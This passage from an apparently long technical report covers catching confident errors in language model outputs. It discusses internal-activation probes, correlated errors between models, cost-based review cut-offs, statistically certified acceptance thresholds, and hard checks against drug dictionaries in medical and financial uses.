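| Right answers, as a share of all | 69.9% | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| Confident answers, as a share of all | 82% | 36% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of confident ones | 23% | 15% | about 20% |
| AUROC on confident answers, probe | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
| AUROC on confident answers, best output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
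| Errors caught by reviewing 20%, probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| Errors caught by reviewing 20%, P(True) | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| Confidently wrong answers caught by reviewing 20%, probe | 40% | 26% | 33% |
| Confidently wrong answers caught by reviewing 20%, P(True) | 23% | 7% | 22% |

About 62% of Qwen's errors were confident, compared with 44% of Gemma's and 13% of Llama's. A filter that flagged any disagreement among a model's answers to a question would have missed all of these confident errors. Llama was the least accurate of the three, but its answers varied more, so resampling would have exposed a larger share of its errors.

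On the confident FinQA answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best output signal, either P(True) or a token probability. The paper's abstract gives slightly wider ranges, 0.68–0.77 and 0.55–0.63, which also cover TAT-QA. The probe's lead was smaller on TAT-QA, and for two of the three models the lead could have been due to chance, because each model gave only 44 to 74 confidently wrong answers on that dataset.

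An AUROC of 0.77 also overstates the probe's contribution. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which contains no knowledge of finance, and that probe still reached 0.625 by using surface features of the text. The 0.77 should therefore be compared with 0.625 rather than with 0.5, the score for random guessing.

The probe was most useful for wrong calculations and wrong signs. In 38% to 53% of the confidently wrong answers, the model had found the right numbers but used the wrong operation or made an arithmetic slip. A model can make the same slip nine times, and the slip is hard to detect from the model's output signals.

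The probe moderately improves the choice of which answers to review. Reviewing the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe rated most doubtful caught 45% of all errors, compared with 37% when P(True) was used to rank the answers and 20% when they were selected at random. With Llama, the probe caught only two percentage points more than P(True). Even the probe left at least 60% of each model's confidently wrong answers unreviewed.

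A probe trained on one of the two question sets lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when Wang tested it on the other, and usually did worse than the output signals, which needed no training. A bank would therefore have to train a separate probe for each task. Wang tested no models above 9 billion parameters and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the error rates may not apply to current frontier models.

### Tests on newer models

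Tests on closed frontier models have to rely on repeated answers and stated confidence, and the repeated answers show that models still give consistent answers that are wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each question in eight different ways. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer all eight times on 80.9% of questions, and 21.5% of those answers were wrong. The equivalent error rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were 19% to 21%.

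The rate of consistent errors depends heavily on the task. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label 93 items in legal documents 12 times each. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label every time for 76 items, and 6 of those labels were wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 77 items, and 11 were wrong. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on whether someone could safely take more of an over-the-counter medicine. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most consistent, at 93.6% over five runs, but it was right only 54.8% of the time.

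Resampling still catches many mistakes. GPT-5 got about 28 of 1,037 older questions from the US law school admission test wrong on its first answer, and a majority vote over five answers corrected 18 of them. Most of its errors on those questions therefore varied from one answer to the next, although Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, describes leading models' errors on the test as deterministic.

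Stated confidence has improved more clearly, at least on some tasks. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify who wrote a text, which they usually couldn't do. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% and 0.4% of all answers. The two Gemini 4 models did so in 3.1% and 3.3%.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated on average and still be a weak filter for errors. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, but it was only 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

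The evidence from finance is less encouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Adding irrelevant documents reduced Fable 5's accuracy from 89.4% to 77.9%. The test is small and its documents are synthetic, but finding a few facts among many files is close to real financial work.

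### The arithmetic of two layers

A second layer could catch the confident errors, but its own catch rate doesn't reveal how many. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of wrong outputs. The share that passes both is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

If two layers each miss 20% of errors, the share that passes both depends on how much their misses overlap. If the layers fail independently, 4% of errors pass, which is 8 of the 200 wrong outputs in the earlier example. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% pass, or 40 outputs. If the second layer happens to catch everything the first misses, no errors remain.

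Most pairs of layers will fall between 4% and 20%. If *m₁* and *m₂* are the shares the layers miss and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = *m₁m₂* + *ρ*√(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*)*m₂*(1 − *m₂*)).

If two layers each miss 20% of errors, the probability that both miss the same error is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an idea of how large this correlation can be between models. In the study, models judged which of two answers was better, and the researchers compared their mistakes. Frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. Between frontier and open-weight models, it was 0.07.

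Two layers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 10.7% if their misses had a correlation of 0.42. Replacing the second layer with one that misses 40%, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first layer's, would lower the combined miss rate to 9.4%. The weaker check would be slightly more useful because it fails on different cases. These correlations come from judging pairs of answers, so an organization would need to measure its own.

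A second layer also adds false alarms. If each layer independently flags 10% of correct outputs, together they flag 19%. In the earlier example, reviewers would receive 1,862 correct outputs instead of 980.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The second layer can be another language model, but how much it adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

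*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a different one.

Two models can also make the same error with high confidence. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 GPQA questions. Both models were wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, usually with each model giving largely consistent answers when asked repeatedly. The sample is small, but it shows that agreement between two companies' models doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

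Requiring every model to agree is stricter than taking a majority vote and can work much better. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used four models from different families. They were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 GPQA questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were grading mistakes, and the genuine errors came from shared assumptions. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. The drawback is that every disagreement must be settled another way, such as by human review.

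Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B were also self-consistent errors of Llama-3.1-70B. This much lower figure is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' because it counts all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. If a second model fails on 16% of the questions the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overall overlap would also be 9.6%. A stronger second model can therefore help a lot even if the two tend to give the same wrong answer when both fail.

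### Which second check adds most

Company or model family is a poor guide to choosing a second model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The study also tested six combinations of models in place of a single judging model. The combination whose errors least resembled the judge's improved accuracy by 10.0 percentage points, while the one whose errors were most similar improved it by 3.0. Six combinations is a small sample, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

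Changing models usually helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's activations, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the second model's size mattered more than its family. Two models of about 70 billion parameters gave AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.88, and two 3-billion-parameter models gave 0.84 and 0.85.

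But a second model can also be confidently wrong. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that GPT-6 models were overconfident when they judged whether text contained hallucinations. On one type of hallucination, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

Outside evidence helps correct errors that more answers from the model can't fix. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on the much harder MedXpertQA, 79% were. Telling the model to argue against its answer changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved evidence against the answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

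That difference is useful, but at least 73% of the wrong verdicts still got through. Since most unanimous answers were already right, many of the changes would also have been false alarms. Looking up the answer may work better when a clear rule exists. In *AusClinBench*, live web search raised every model's accuracy to between 84% and 95%.

The most useful second check therefore usually brings in information the model didn't have or didn't use. An exact comparison with a current drug dictionary can catch an outdated dose no matter how often the model repeats it. Comparing a summary with the patient's full record can catch omissions. If the record itself is wrong, this comparison will only confirm the error, so the check needs another source, such as the pharmacy's records or the patient.

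The developers of any second check should test it on errors that the uncertainty filter let through, because a check that catches 80% of all errors may catch a much smaller share of these.

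## Setting the cut-off for acceptance

In the antibiotic example, the same semantic entropy of 0.37 led to review under one cut-off and acceptance under another. The right cut-off depends on how much effort a review takes, how much harm an error does and how well the score predicts errors.

### Weighing a review against an error

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can refuse to classify a doubtful case. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs *c*, the system should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, for which the system should answer only above 80%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost to vary from case to case, so a drug dose and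 an appointment time can have different cut-offs.

In layered verification, a refusal sends the output to a reviewer, who may miss the error. Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being wrong, a review costs *r*, an uncaught error costs *C*, and the reviewer catches a fraction *h* of errors. The expected costs are

- accepting: *pC*
- reviewing: *r* + (1 − *h*)*pC*

Accepting is cheaper when *pC* < *r* + (1 − *h*)*pC*, which simplifies to

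*p* < *r* / (*hC*).

If a review costs $10, an error costs $2,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, a review saves money only when the chance of error is above 10 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 0.625%. If an error costs $200,000, this limit falls to 0.00625%, or one in 16,000. A reviewer who catches fewer errors raises the limit, because each review then prevents less harm.

At the 0.625% limit, reviewers catch one error per 200 reviews on average. Those reviews cost $2,000, the same as the error would have cost. Reviewing the most doubtful outputs catches far more errors for the same money. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's general result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and refusals equals the rejection threshold, so each further cut in the error rate takes more refusals than the last.

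The formula assumes that a review never makes an answer worse. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, instead gives every reviewed field the same remaining error probability, *r_H*. Accepting is then cheaper when *p* < *r_H* + *r*/*C*. If 0.1% of reviewed fields end up wrong, the limit for the $200,000 error is 0.105%, about 17 times higher than before. Under this assumption, review can make a nearly certain answer more likely to be wrong. An organization therefore needs to know how often its reviewers introduce errors as well as how often they miss them.

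### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, but most doubt scores aren't probabilities. For example, a semantic entropy of 0.37 doesn't mean the answer has a 37% chance of being wrong.

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 2% of answers with a stated error probability of 2% are wrong. To calibrate a raw score, developers label a sample of outputs as right or wrong and fit a curve from score to error frequency. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Neither method reverses the order of any two answers, so calibration can't correct a filter that ranks errors badly.

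The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which software computes by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence. Another is the Brier score, the average of the squared gap (*s* − *y*)² from the calibration reward that Luo and colleagues tested. Lonkar warns that the calibration error depends on the choice of bins and can hide bad calibration in a subgroup. The calibration error also has to be measured on the thing being accepted, because a model can be rightly confident about every digit of an amount and still enter a credit as a debit.

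Calibration matters mainly near the cut-off. If the rule is to accept answers with more than an 80% chance of being correct, it should accept an answer whether its true probability is 88% or 96%. But near a strict cut-off, there are very few errors to learn from. Among 1,000 outputs that each have a 0.625% chance of being wrong, about six will be wrong. At 0.00625%, it takes 16,000 outputs on average to find one error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are misestimated, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

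### A limit on each answer or on the average

Because the probability that an individual output is wrong is so hard to verify, methods that offer a guarantee usually limit the accepted-error rate. That rate is an average, so the guarantee is weaker than one that covers each output.

Suppose a system accepts 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and 1,000 have a 5% chance. About 95 will be wrong, so the system meets a 1% limit on the average error rate. But the 1,000 doubtful outputs each have a chance of error eight times the 0.625% limit from the cost rule. Reviewing them would cost $10,000 and catch about 40 errors that would have cost $80,000.

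An organization can therefore use the cost rule to identify which outputs are worth reviewing and propose a cut-off. It can then check that cut-off using a limit on the average, which shows how many errors to expect among the remaining outputs.

### Certifying a threshold

The simplest way to meet a limit on the average is to label a sample and choose the loosest cut-off whose observed error rate is low enough. This tends to pick a cut-off that was lucky in that sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by treating each candidate cut-off as a hypothesis to test. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the same logic for language model answers. The steps are:

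1. **Set the terms.** The organization chooses a limit on the accepted-error rate, a confidence level such as 95%, and a short list of candidate cut-offs, all before seeing any labels.
2. **Label a sample.** The model and the filter process a sample of local cases, and people mark each output right or wrong.
3. **Compute an upper bound.** For each cut-off, software counts the accepted outputs and the errors among them. It then computes the highest true error rate that is still compatible with so few errors. Dong and Shinnou recommend the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for right-or-wrong labels. *Learn then Test* states the same comparison as a p-value.
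4. **Correct for the number of tries.** With five candidates and 95% confidence overall, the Bonferroni correction tests each one at 99%.
5. **Choose.** The certified threshold is the loosest cut-off whose upper bound is within the limit. If there isn't one, the limit is unattainable with that model, filter and sample.

The table shows a hypothetical sample of 1,000 labelled outputs with a limit of 2%.

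| Cut-off on semantic entropy | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 550 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 700 | 5 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.4 | 800 | 10 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 17 | 1.9% | 3.2% |

The observed rate is below 2% at every cut-off, so the simple method would give a cut-off of 0.6. The certified cut-off is 0.3, so the antibiotic answer, with a score of 0.37, goes to a person.

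The Bonferroni correction makes each test stricter as the number of candidate cut-offs grows. Fixed-sequence testing starts at the strictest cut-off, tests each in turn at the full 95% level and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction because the order is fixed in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that it certified considerably more than Bonferroni in their experiments. In the example, it would stop at the same place, because the 95% bound at 0.4 is 2.1%.

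The 95% refers to the procedure. If many hospitals followed it with their own samples, at least 95% of them would get either no threshold or one that truly meets the limit. The others would get a threshold that is too loose, and they could not tell this from their samples.

### How many labels a limit needs

Even a perfect record doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *η*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *η*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above *η* with 95% confidence, that chance must be 5% or less, so

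*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *η*).

For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 accepted outputs without an error. For 0.1%, it gives 2,995, which Lonkar also calculates for critical fields in financial documents. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a good approximation. Clinicians in the *CARE* study needed 11 minutes per document. At that rate, 299 documents take about 55 hours and 2,995 take about 550 hours.

These sample sizes are minimums. One error in the sample raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 accepted outputs to 473, and two errors raise it to 628. Choosing among ten cut-offs with a Bonferroni correction raises it to 528 even if the sample contains no errors. The filter in the first example had an accepted-error rate of 0.45%, but a sample of 299 of its accepted outputs would be free of errors only about 26% of the time. A hospital that labels only the minimum will therefore often fail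 to certify a filter that meets the limit.

Showing that the average error rate is within a limit as strict as 0.00625% would take about 48,000 error-free outputs, or nearly 8,800 hours of checking, which isn't realistic for a local sample. For errors that cost $200,000, an organization will usually need an exact domain check or a person who reads every output.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

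Conformal risk control asks for less evidence and promises less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the loosest setting that satisfies

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × average loss + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit,

where *n* is the number of labelled cases and *B* is the largest possible loss. The second term treats the next case as if it will go as badly as possible. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong output that the filter accepts and 0 for everything else. With 1,000 labelled cases and a limit of 1%, the rule allows nine accepted errors, since (9 + 1) / 1,001 is just under 1%. In the table above it would again choose 0.3.

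This limit counts accepted errors as a share of all outputs. The proof requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter, which is true of the number of accepted errors. The error rate among accepted outputs can rise, because a stricter cut-off can remove mostly right answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. One repair replaces each loss with the worst loss at any stricter setting, which is valid but can be wasteful. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that correcting the average curve instead is less wasteful, but the guarantee then holds only as the sample becomes very large. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two parts and shows that the guarantee comes from the stability of the chosen setting, so other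 stable procedures can qualify too.

The larger weakness is that the guarantee applies only to the average over all the samples an organization might have drawn. In one test on images of gut polyps, the limit on the missed share of the polyp was 10%. The missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit. A hospital draws only one sample, so a certified threshold is usually closer to what it needs.

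### A test on medical images

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) measured how much certified thresholds could reduce review. Five open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B, answered questions about medical images from three collections: SLAKE (X-rays, CT and MRI), GMAI-MMBench (multiple-choice questions from many specialties) and PATH-VQA (pathology). On average, the models answered 60.9% of the SLAKE questions correctly, but they got only 47.2% right in GMAI-MMBench and 39.5% in PATH-VQA.

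The researchers tried nine confidence scores, including token probabilities, P(True) and probes trained on ordinary photographs. They used half of each collection to set thresholds and the other half to test them. They used Learn-then-Test to search 100 candidate thresholds for those that kept the accepted-error rate below 20%, 10% or 5% with 95% confidence.

The table gives the share of answers accepted at the 20% tolerance, with one threshold for all five models.

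| | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best score without medical training | 11.5% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Best probe trained on local labels | 37.6% | 9.3% | 11.4% |
| Labelled questions used for that probe | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Half of the labels in the last row were used to train the probe and the other half to certify its threshold. 250 labels or fewer were not enough to certify a threshold for the five models together.

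A hospital would normally use one model, and single models did better. On SLAKE, the best untrained scores certified 47.8% to 54.6% of answers from the three most accurate models, and local training raised the figure for InternVL3.5-14B to 70.0%. But training leaves fewer labels for certification. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, one probe certified 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when half were used for training.

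At a 10% tolerance, the study could not certify a threshold for the five models together, with or without training, except in one of five random draws in a side test that divided the labels unevenly. Single models reached at most 26.9%. At 5%, the study certified nothing in any of 462 combinations. For a single model, its method needed at least 168 accepted answers without an error to certify 5%. The likely reason nothing was certified on GMAI-MMBench is that even the most confident answers contained too many errors. A shortage of labels can't be the main reason there, because the benchmark had over 10,000.

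Uncertified cut-offs exceeded the 20% tolerance far more often than certified ones. Cut-offs chosen by observed error rate exceeded it on the test half in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for certified cut-offs. A fixed cut-off of 0.8 on the probes' confidence exceeded it in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted anything.

The usual quality measures, AUROC and calibration error, didn't predict how many answers could be certified. On GMAI-MMBench, two scores had almost the same AUROC, 0.627 and 0.625, but 2.1% of answers could be certified with the first and 7.1% with the second. On SLAKE, fewer answers could be certified with the best-calibrated score than with token probabilities. Certification depends on the error rate among the most confident answers, while AUROC and calibration error average over all answers.

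The study also shows that a certificate can easily be wrong if related answers are treated as independent. All five models answered every question, and their errors tended to coincide. One probe appeared to certify 26.9% of SLAKE answers when the researchers treated the answers as independent, but only 6.0% when they counted each question once. On the test half, the first threshold gave an error rate of 20.9%, averaged over questions, which exceeded the promised limit. The second gave 9.1%. SLAKE also has about 12 questions per image. Counting each image once left only 180 independent units, and the probe then certified nothing, although the locally trained version still certified 30.6%.

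These models are weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a hospital could certify today. Even so, 20% is a very loose tolerance, 32 times the 0.625% limit in the cost example, and the researchers chose it only for illustration.

### Errors that come in clusters

Documents have the same problem as images, because one document contains many fields. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, examined 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 shop receipts, of which only 49.0% were correct. The aim was to accept fields automatically while keeping the accepted-error rate at or below 10%. Gurram found three ways in which a common procedure fails:

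- **Clustering.** Fields on the same receipt tend to be wrong together, so 1,000 fields carried about as much information as 500 independent ones.
- **Reusing the labels.** When the same fields trained the score and set its cut-off, the system accepted 41.6% of fields with an error rate of 12.7%, and it broke the limit in 95% of random splits. Training on one half and setting the cut-off on the other gave 26.6% at 9.2%.
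- **Tied scores.** A fault removed one component of the score, and the number of distinct values fell from 1,702 to 257, which left large groups of tied fields that no cut-off could split. Removing the same component from intact data cut the certified share from 3.0% to 0.1%.

Stronger guarantees accepted far fewer fields.

| Guarantee at a 10% limit | Fields accepted | Accepted-error rate | Splits over the limit |
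|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On average only | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Certified, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| Certified, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Certified, with each receipt as one unit | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the first uses a more powerful score than the others and the last limits the average error rate per receipt. Still, the first row shows that a guarantee that holds only on average gives a single user little assurance, since almost half of the splits exceeded the limit. Only the method in the last row rests on an assumption that fits receipts, but it certified nothing in nearly half of the splits.

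### When the cases change

Every method here assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that a new scanner, a different mix of patients or a new style of question can end the guarantee, and the site must then label and certify again. Dong and Shinnou also require the model and its sampling settings to stay fixed, so the site must also repeat this work when a vendor updates the model. The same applies when a new guideline makes previously correct answers wrong.

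The certificate does not show when this happens, so an organization also needs to audit a sample of accepted outputs after launch. Conformal risk control has an extension for shifted data, but using it requires knowing how the new cases differ from the old ones.

### Subgroups and faulty labels

An average error rate can also hide a group of outputs with a much higher rate. If 90% of a hospital's accepted outputs have an error rate of 0.5% and the other 10%, which might be all the psychiatry notes, have a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is 1%.

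One remedy is to certify a separate threshold for each group, but each threshold needs its own labels. Ten departments with a 1% limit need at least 299 error-free accepted outputs each, or 528 each if the hospital wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once. Separate thresholds can raise or lower the accepted share. Gurram grouped fields by how clearly the extracted value could be traced to a place on the page. Using separate thresholds for these groups raised the certified share from 9.1% to 17.1% on the receipts, but lowered it from 28.0% to 14.9% on a set of easier forms. The gain on receipts also disappeared with two weaker models, so grouping should be tested before anyone relies on it.

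The labels can be wrong too. If labellers overlook one error in five, a threshold certified at a 1% error rate could have a true error rate of 1.25%. If they are too strict, the threshold accepts fewer answers than it could but stays safe. *Adapt or Calibrate?* used GPT-5-mini to label the answers. On 200 free-text answers, it disagreed with a human annotator, who was not a clinician, on 7, and in 6 of those it rejected an answer that the human accepted. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on 16 and accepted 15 that the human rejected, which would have made the certificates unsafe.

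Gurram had three people check 149 accepted fields without seeing the automatic labels. Only 2 (1.3%) were wrong, well within the 10% limit, partly because the automatic labels had also been too strict. A small human check like this takes little work and is most useful when another model did the labelling.

### Separate limits for serious errors

All the thresholds so far give every error equal weight, whether it is a misspelled street name or a tenfold overdose. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, answers to the most consequential questions made up 14.9% of all SLAKE answers but only 5.3% of those that one probe would accept at a 20% tolerance. Giving errors on these questions nine times the weight of minor ones roughly halved the share of answers that could be accepted. On GMAI-MMBench, the same weighting raised that share slightly because the models were better at the high-stakes questions. A language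 model drafted the harm categories and no clinician validated them, but the contrast suggests that an organization can't assume easy questions are low-risk.

Weighting alone doesn't solve the problem, because good results on many minor fields can still outweigh bad results on a vital one. Lonkar proves that this is possible for any weighted average. Suppose a system reads nine fields of an invoice perfectly and always gets the tenth, the amount, wrong. It scores 90% on an equal-weighted average and beats a system that gets each field right 85% of the time.

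Lonkar's remedy is to set separate limits, all of which a system must meet. Before testing, each field gets a severity class, from cosmetic to legally critical, based on how the organization will use it. A date might be minor in a search index but critical when it determines a filing deadline. Amounts, identifiers, plus and minus signs, currencies and reporting periods each get their own maximum error rate, and the upper bound for each must be within its maximum. The cost rule supports setting separate limits, since an error that costs 100 times as much calls for a limit 100 times as strict.

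Strict limits on rare errors require many labelled examples. To be 95% confident that five critical fields all meet an error limit of 0.1%, an organization needs at least 4,603 labelled examples of each field, with no system errors on any of them. The examples also have to be independent, and invoices from one supplier's template may not be. Lonkar also limits the share of outputs sent for review to what reviewers have time to check. If no cut-off satisfies all the limits, the system doesn't qualify for automatic acceptance, and the organization shouldn't relax the limits after it has seen the test errors.

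## Checks against medical records and drug data

Some errors are so rare and dangerous that it would take thousands of labelled examples to show that their rate is below a set limit. A domain check can sometimes stop such an error without any statistics. If a model's output names a drug that the source document doesn't mention, software can detect the mismatch and hold the output back, regardless of the model's confidence level.

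Medicine already has many of the lists needed for these checks. Public catalogues such as RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, contain drug names, strengths and forms. The patient's record contains allergies, current drugs and test results.

| What the software checks | What it compares this with | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Drug name | Source document and drug dictionary | A correctly copied drug that is wrong for the patient |
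| Dose, route and frequency | Prescription and drug catalogue | A mistake in the prescription itself |
| Allergy | Patient's allergy list | An allergy that nobody recorded |
| Interaction | Patient's other drugs and an interaction database | A drug missing from the patient's list |
| Statement in a note | Patient's record | An omission, or an error copied from the record |

Even the simple comparisons need some medical knowledge. A chart that lists a penicillin allergy may never mention amoxicillin, so the software also needs a table showing that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

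A database of drug pairs is a safer reference for drug interactions than a language model's memory. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies and found that models often caught most real interactions but raised many false alarms. In one study, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude frequently reported interactions that weren't in the reference list. Models were more reliable in some other studies that gave them reference material.

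### A hard rule for invented drug names

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes three checks built around a model that translates Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English for the drug company GSK. Companies search such reports for new drug risks, so an invented drug name could wrongly implicate one drug and hide a problem with another.

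The researchers distinguish soft checks, which estimate how likely an error is, from hard checks, which give a yes-or-no answer. They reserve hard checks for "never events", the hospital safety term for errors so serious and preventable that they should never happen.

The first check is a soft one that looks for documents that aren't side-effect reports. The software averages the model's internal representations of a document's tokens and measures how far this average is from the most similar reports in the training data. If the distance is too large, the software doesn't send the document to the translation model. The researchers tested this on 80 real reports and 25 other texts: 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles, 7 fake case reports, 2 unrelated Japanese texts and 2 texts in other languages. The AUROC was 0.80, which means that when a real report was paired with an unsuitable text, the check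 rated the real report as more unusual in about one pair in five. This is a rough estimate because the test included only 25 unsuitable texts. Wikipedia articles are also probably easier to detect than the medical letters that might arrive by mistake.

After the translation, the software searches both the original and the translation for names in the company's drug dictionary, which also links brand names to generic ones. Under a hard rule, if a drug appears in only one text, the report leaves the normal process until other software or a person resolves the difference.

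The researchers tested the rule on 20 cases, picked at random from 210 that drug-safety experts had reviewed. It caught every drug name that the model had invented outright. The sample is so small that, even if each case had contained one invented name, a rule that catches only 86% of them would have had a 5% chance of a perfect score. The better argument for the rule is that it will stop the report whenever an invented name is in the dictionary and the source doesn't mention that drug. The remaining risk comes mostly from names that the dictionary lacks and from spelling.

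The rule matches only exact names, so it can't identify a misspelled drug name. If the translation contains only the misspelling, the rule still stops the report because the Japanese name has no match. But if the model also spells the name correctly elsewhere in the translation, the Japanese name has a match and the misspelling gets through.

The rule also compares only which names appear, so it would accept a translation that gives the wrong dose or describes the suspected drug as one the patient merely happened to be taking. Reviewers found wrong doses in 34 of the 210 translations.

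The same method worked less well for side effects, which the software looked up in MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms. Many side effects had no match even in the human translations, possibly because side effects are more likely than drugs to have everyday names. A hard rule is impractical if it stops a large share of correct reports, so such rules work best with vocabulary as distinctive as drug names.

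The last check, another soft one, highlights the tokens where the model's entropy was highest, with different shades for the top 10%, 5% and 1%, so that a reader can look there first. Because the shading is relative, even a perfect translation gets highlights. The researchers illustrated the highlighting with a single report, then compared each report's average entropy with the experts' verdicts. Accurate translations had higher average entropy, so a filter that sent the most uncertain reports to reviewers would have tended to pick the better ones. The researchers suggest that the model may be most confident about the cases it gets wrong. The comparison didn't test whether the highlights fall on the right words within a report, but it gives little reason to rely on them.

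The translation model was weak by current standards. The experts judged only 73 of the 210 translations clinically accurate, and 127 contained a wrong drug name or other incorrect drug information. Newer models presumably make fewer such errors, but the name rule works the same way with any model.

### Halting on a conflict with the catalogue

Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC system applies hard rules to the directions on a prescription. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe how technicians retype a doctor's directions in standard language before a pharmacist checks them. A mistake at this stage can be fatal. One of their examples is typing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" for methotrexate, which can destroy a patient's blood cells if the dose is too high.

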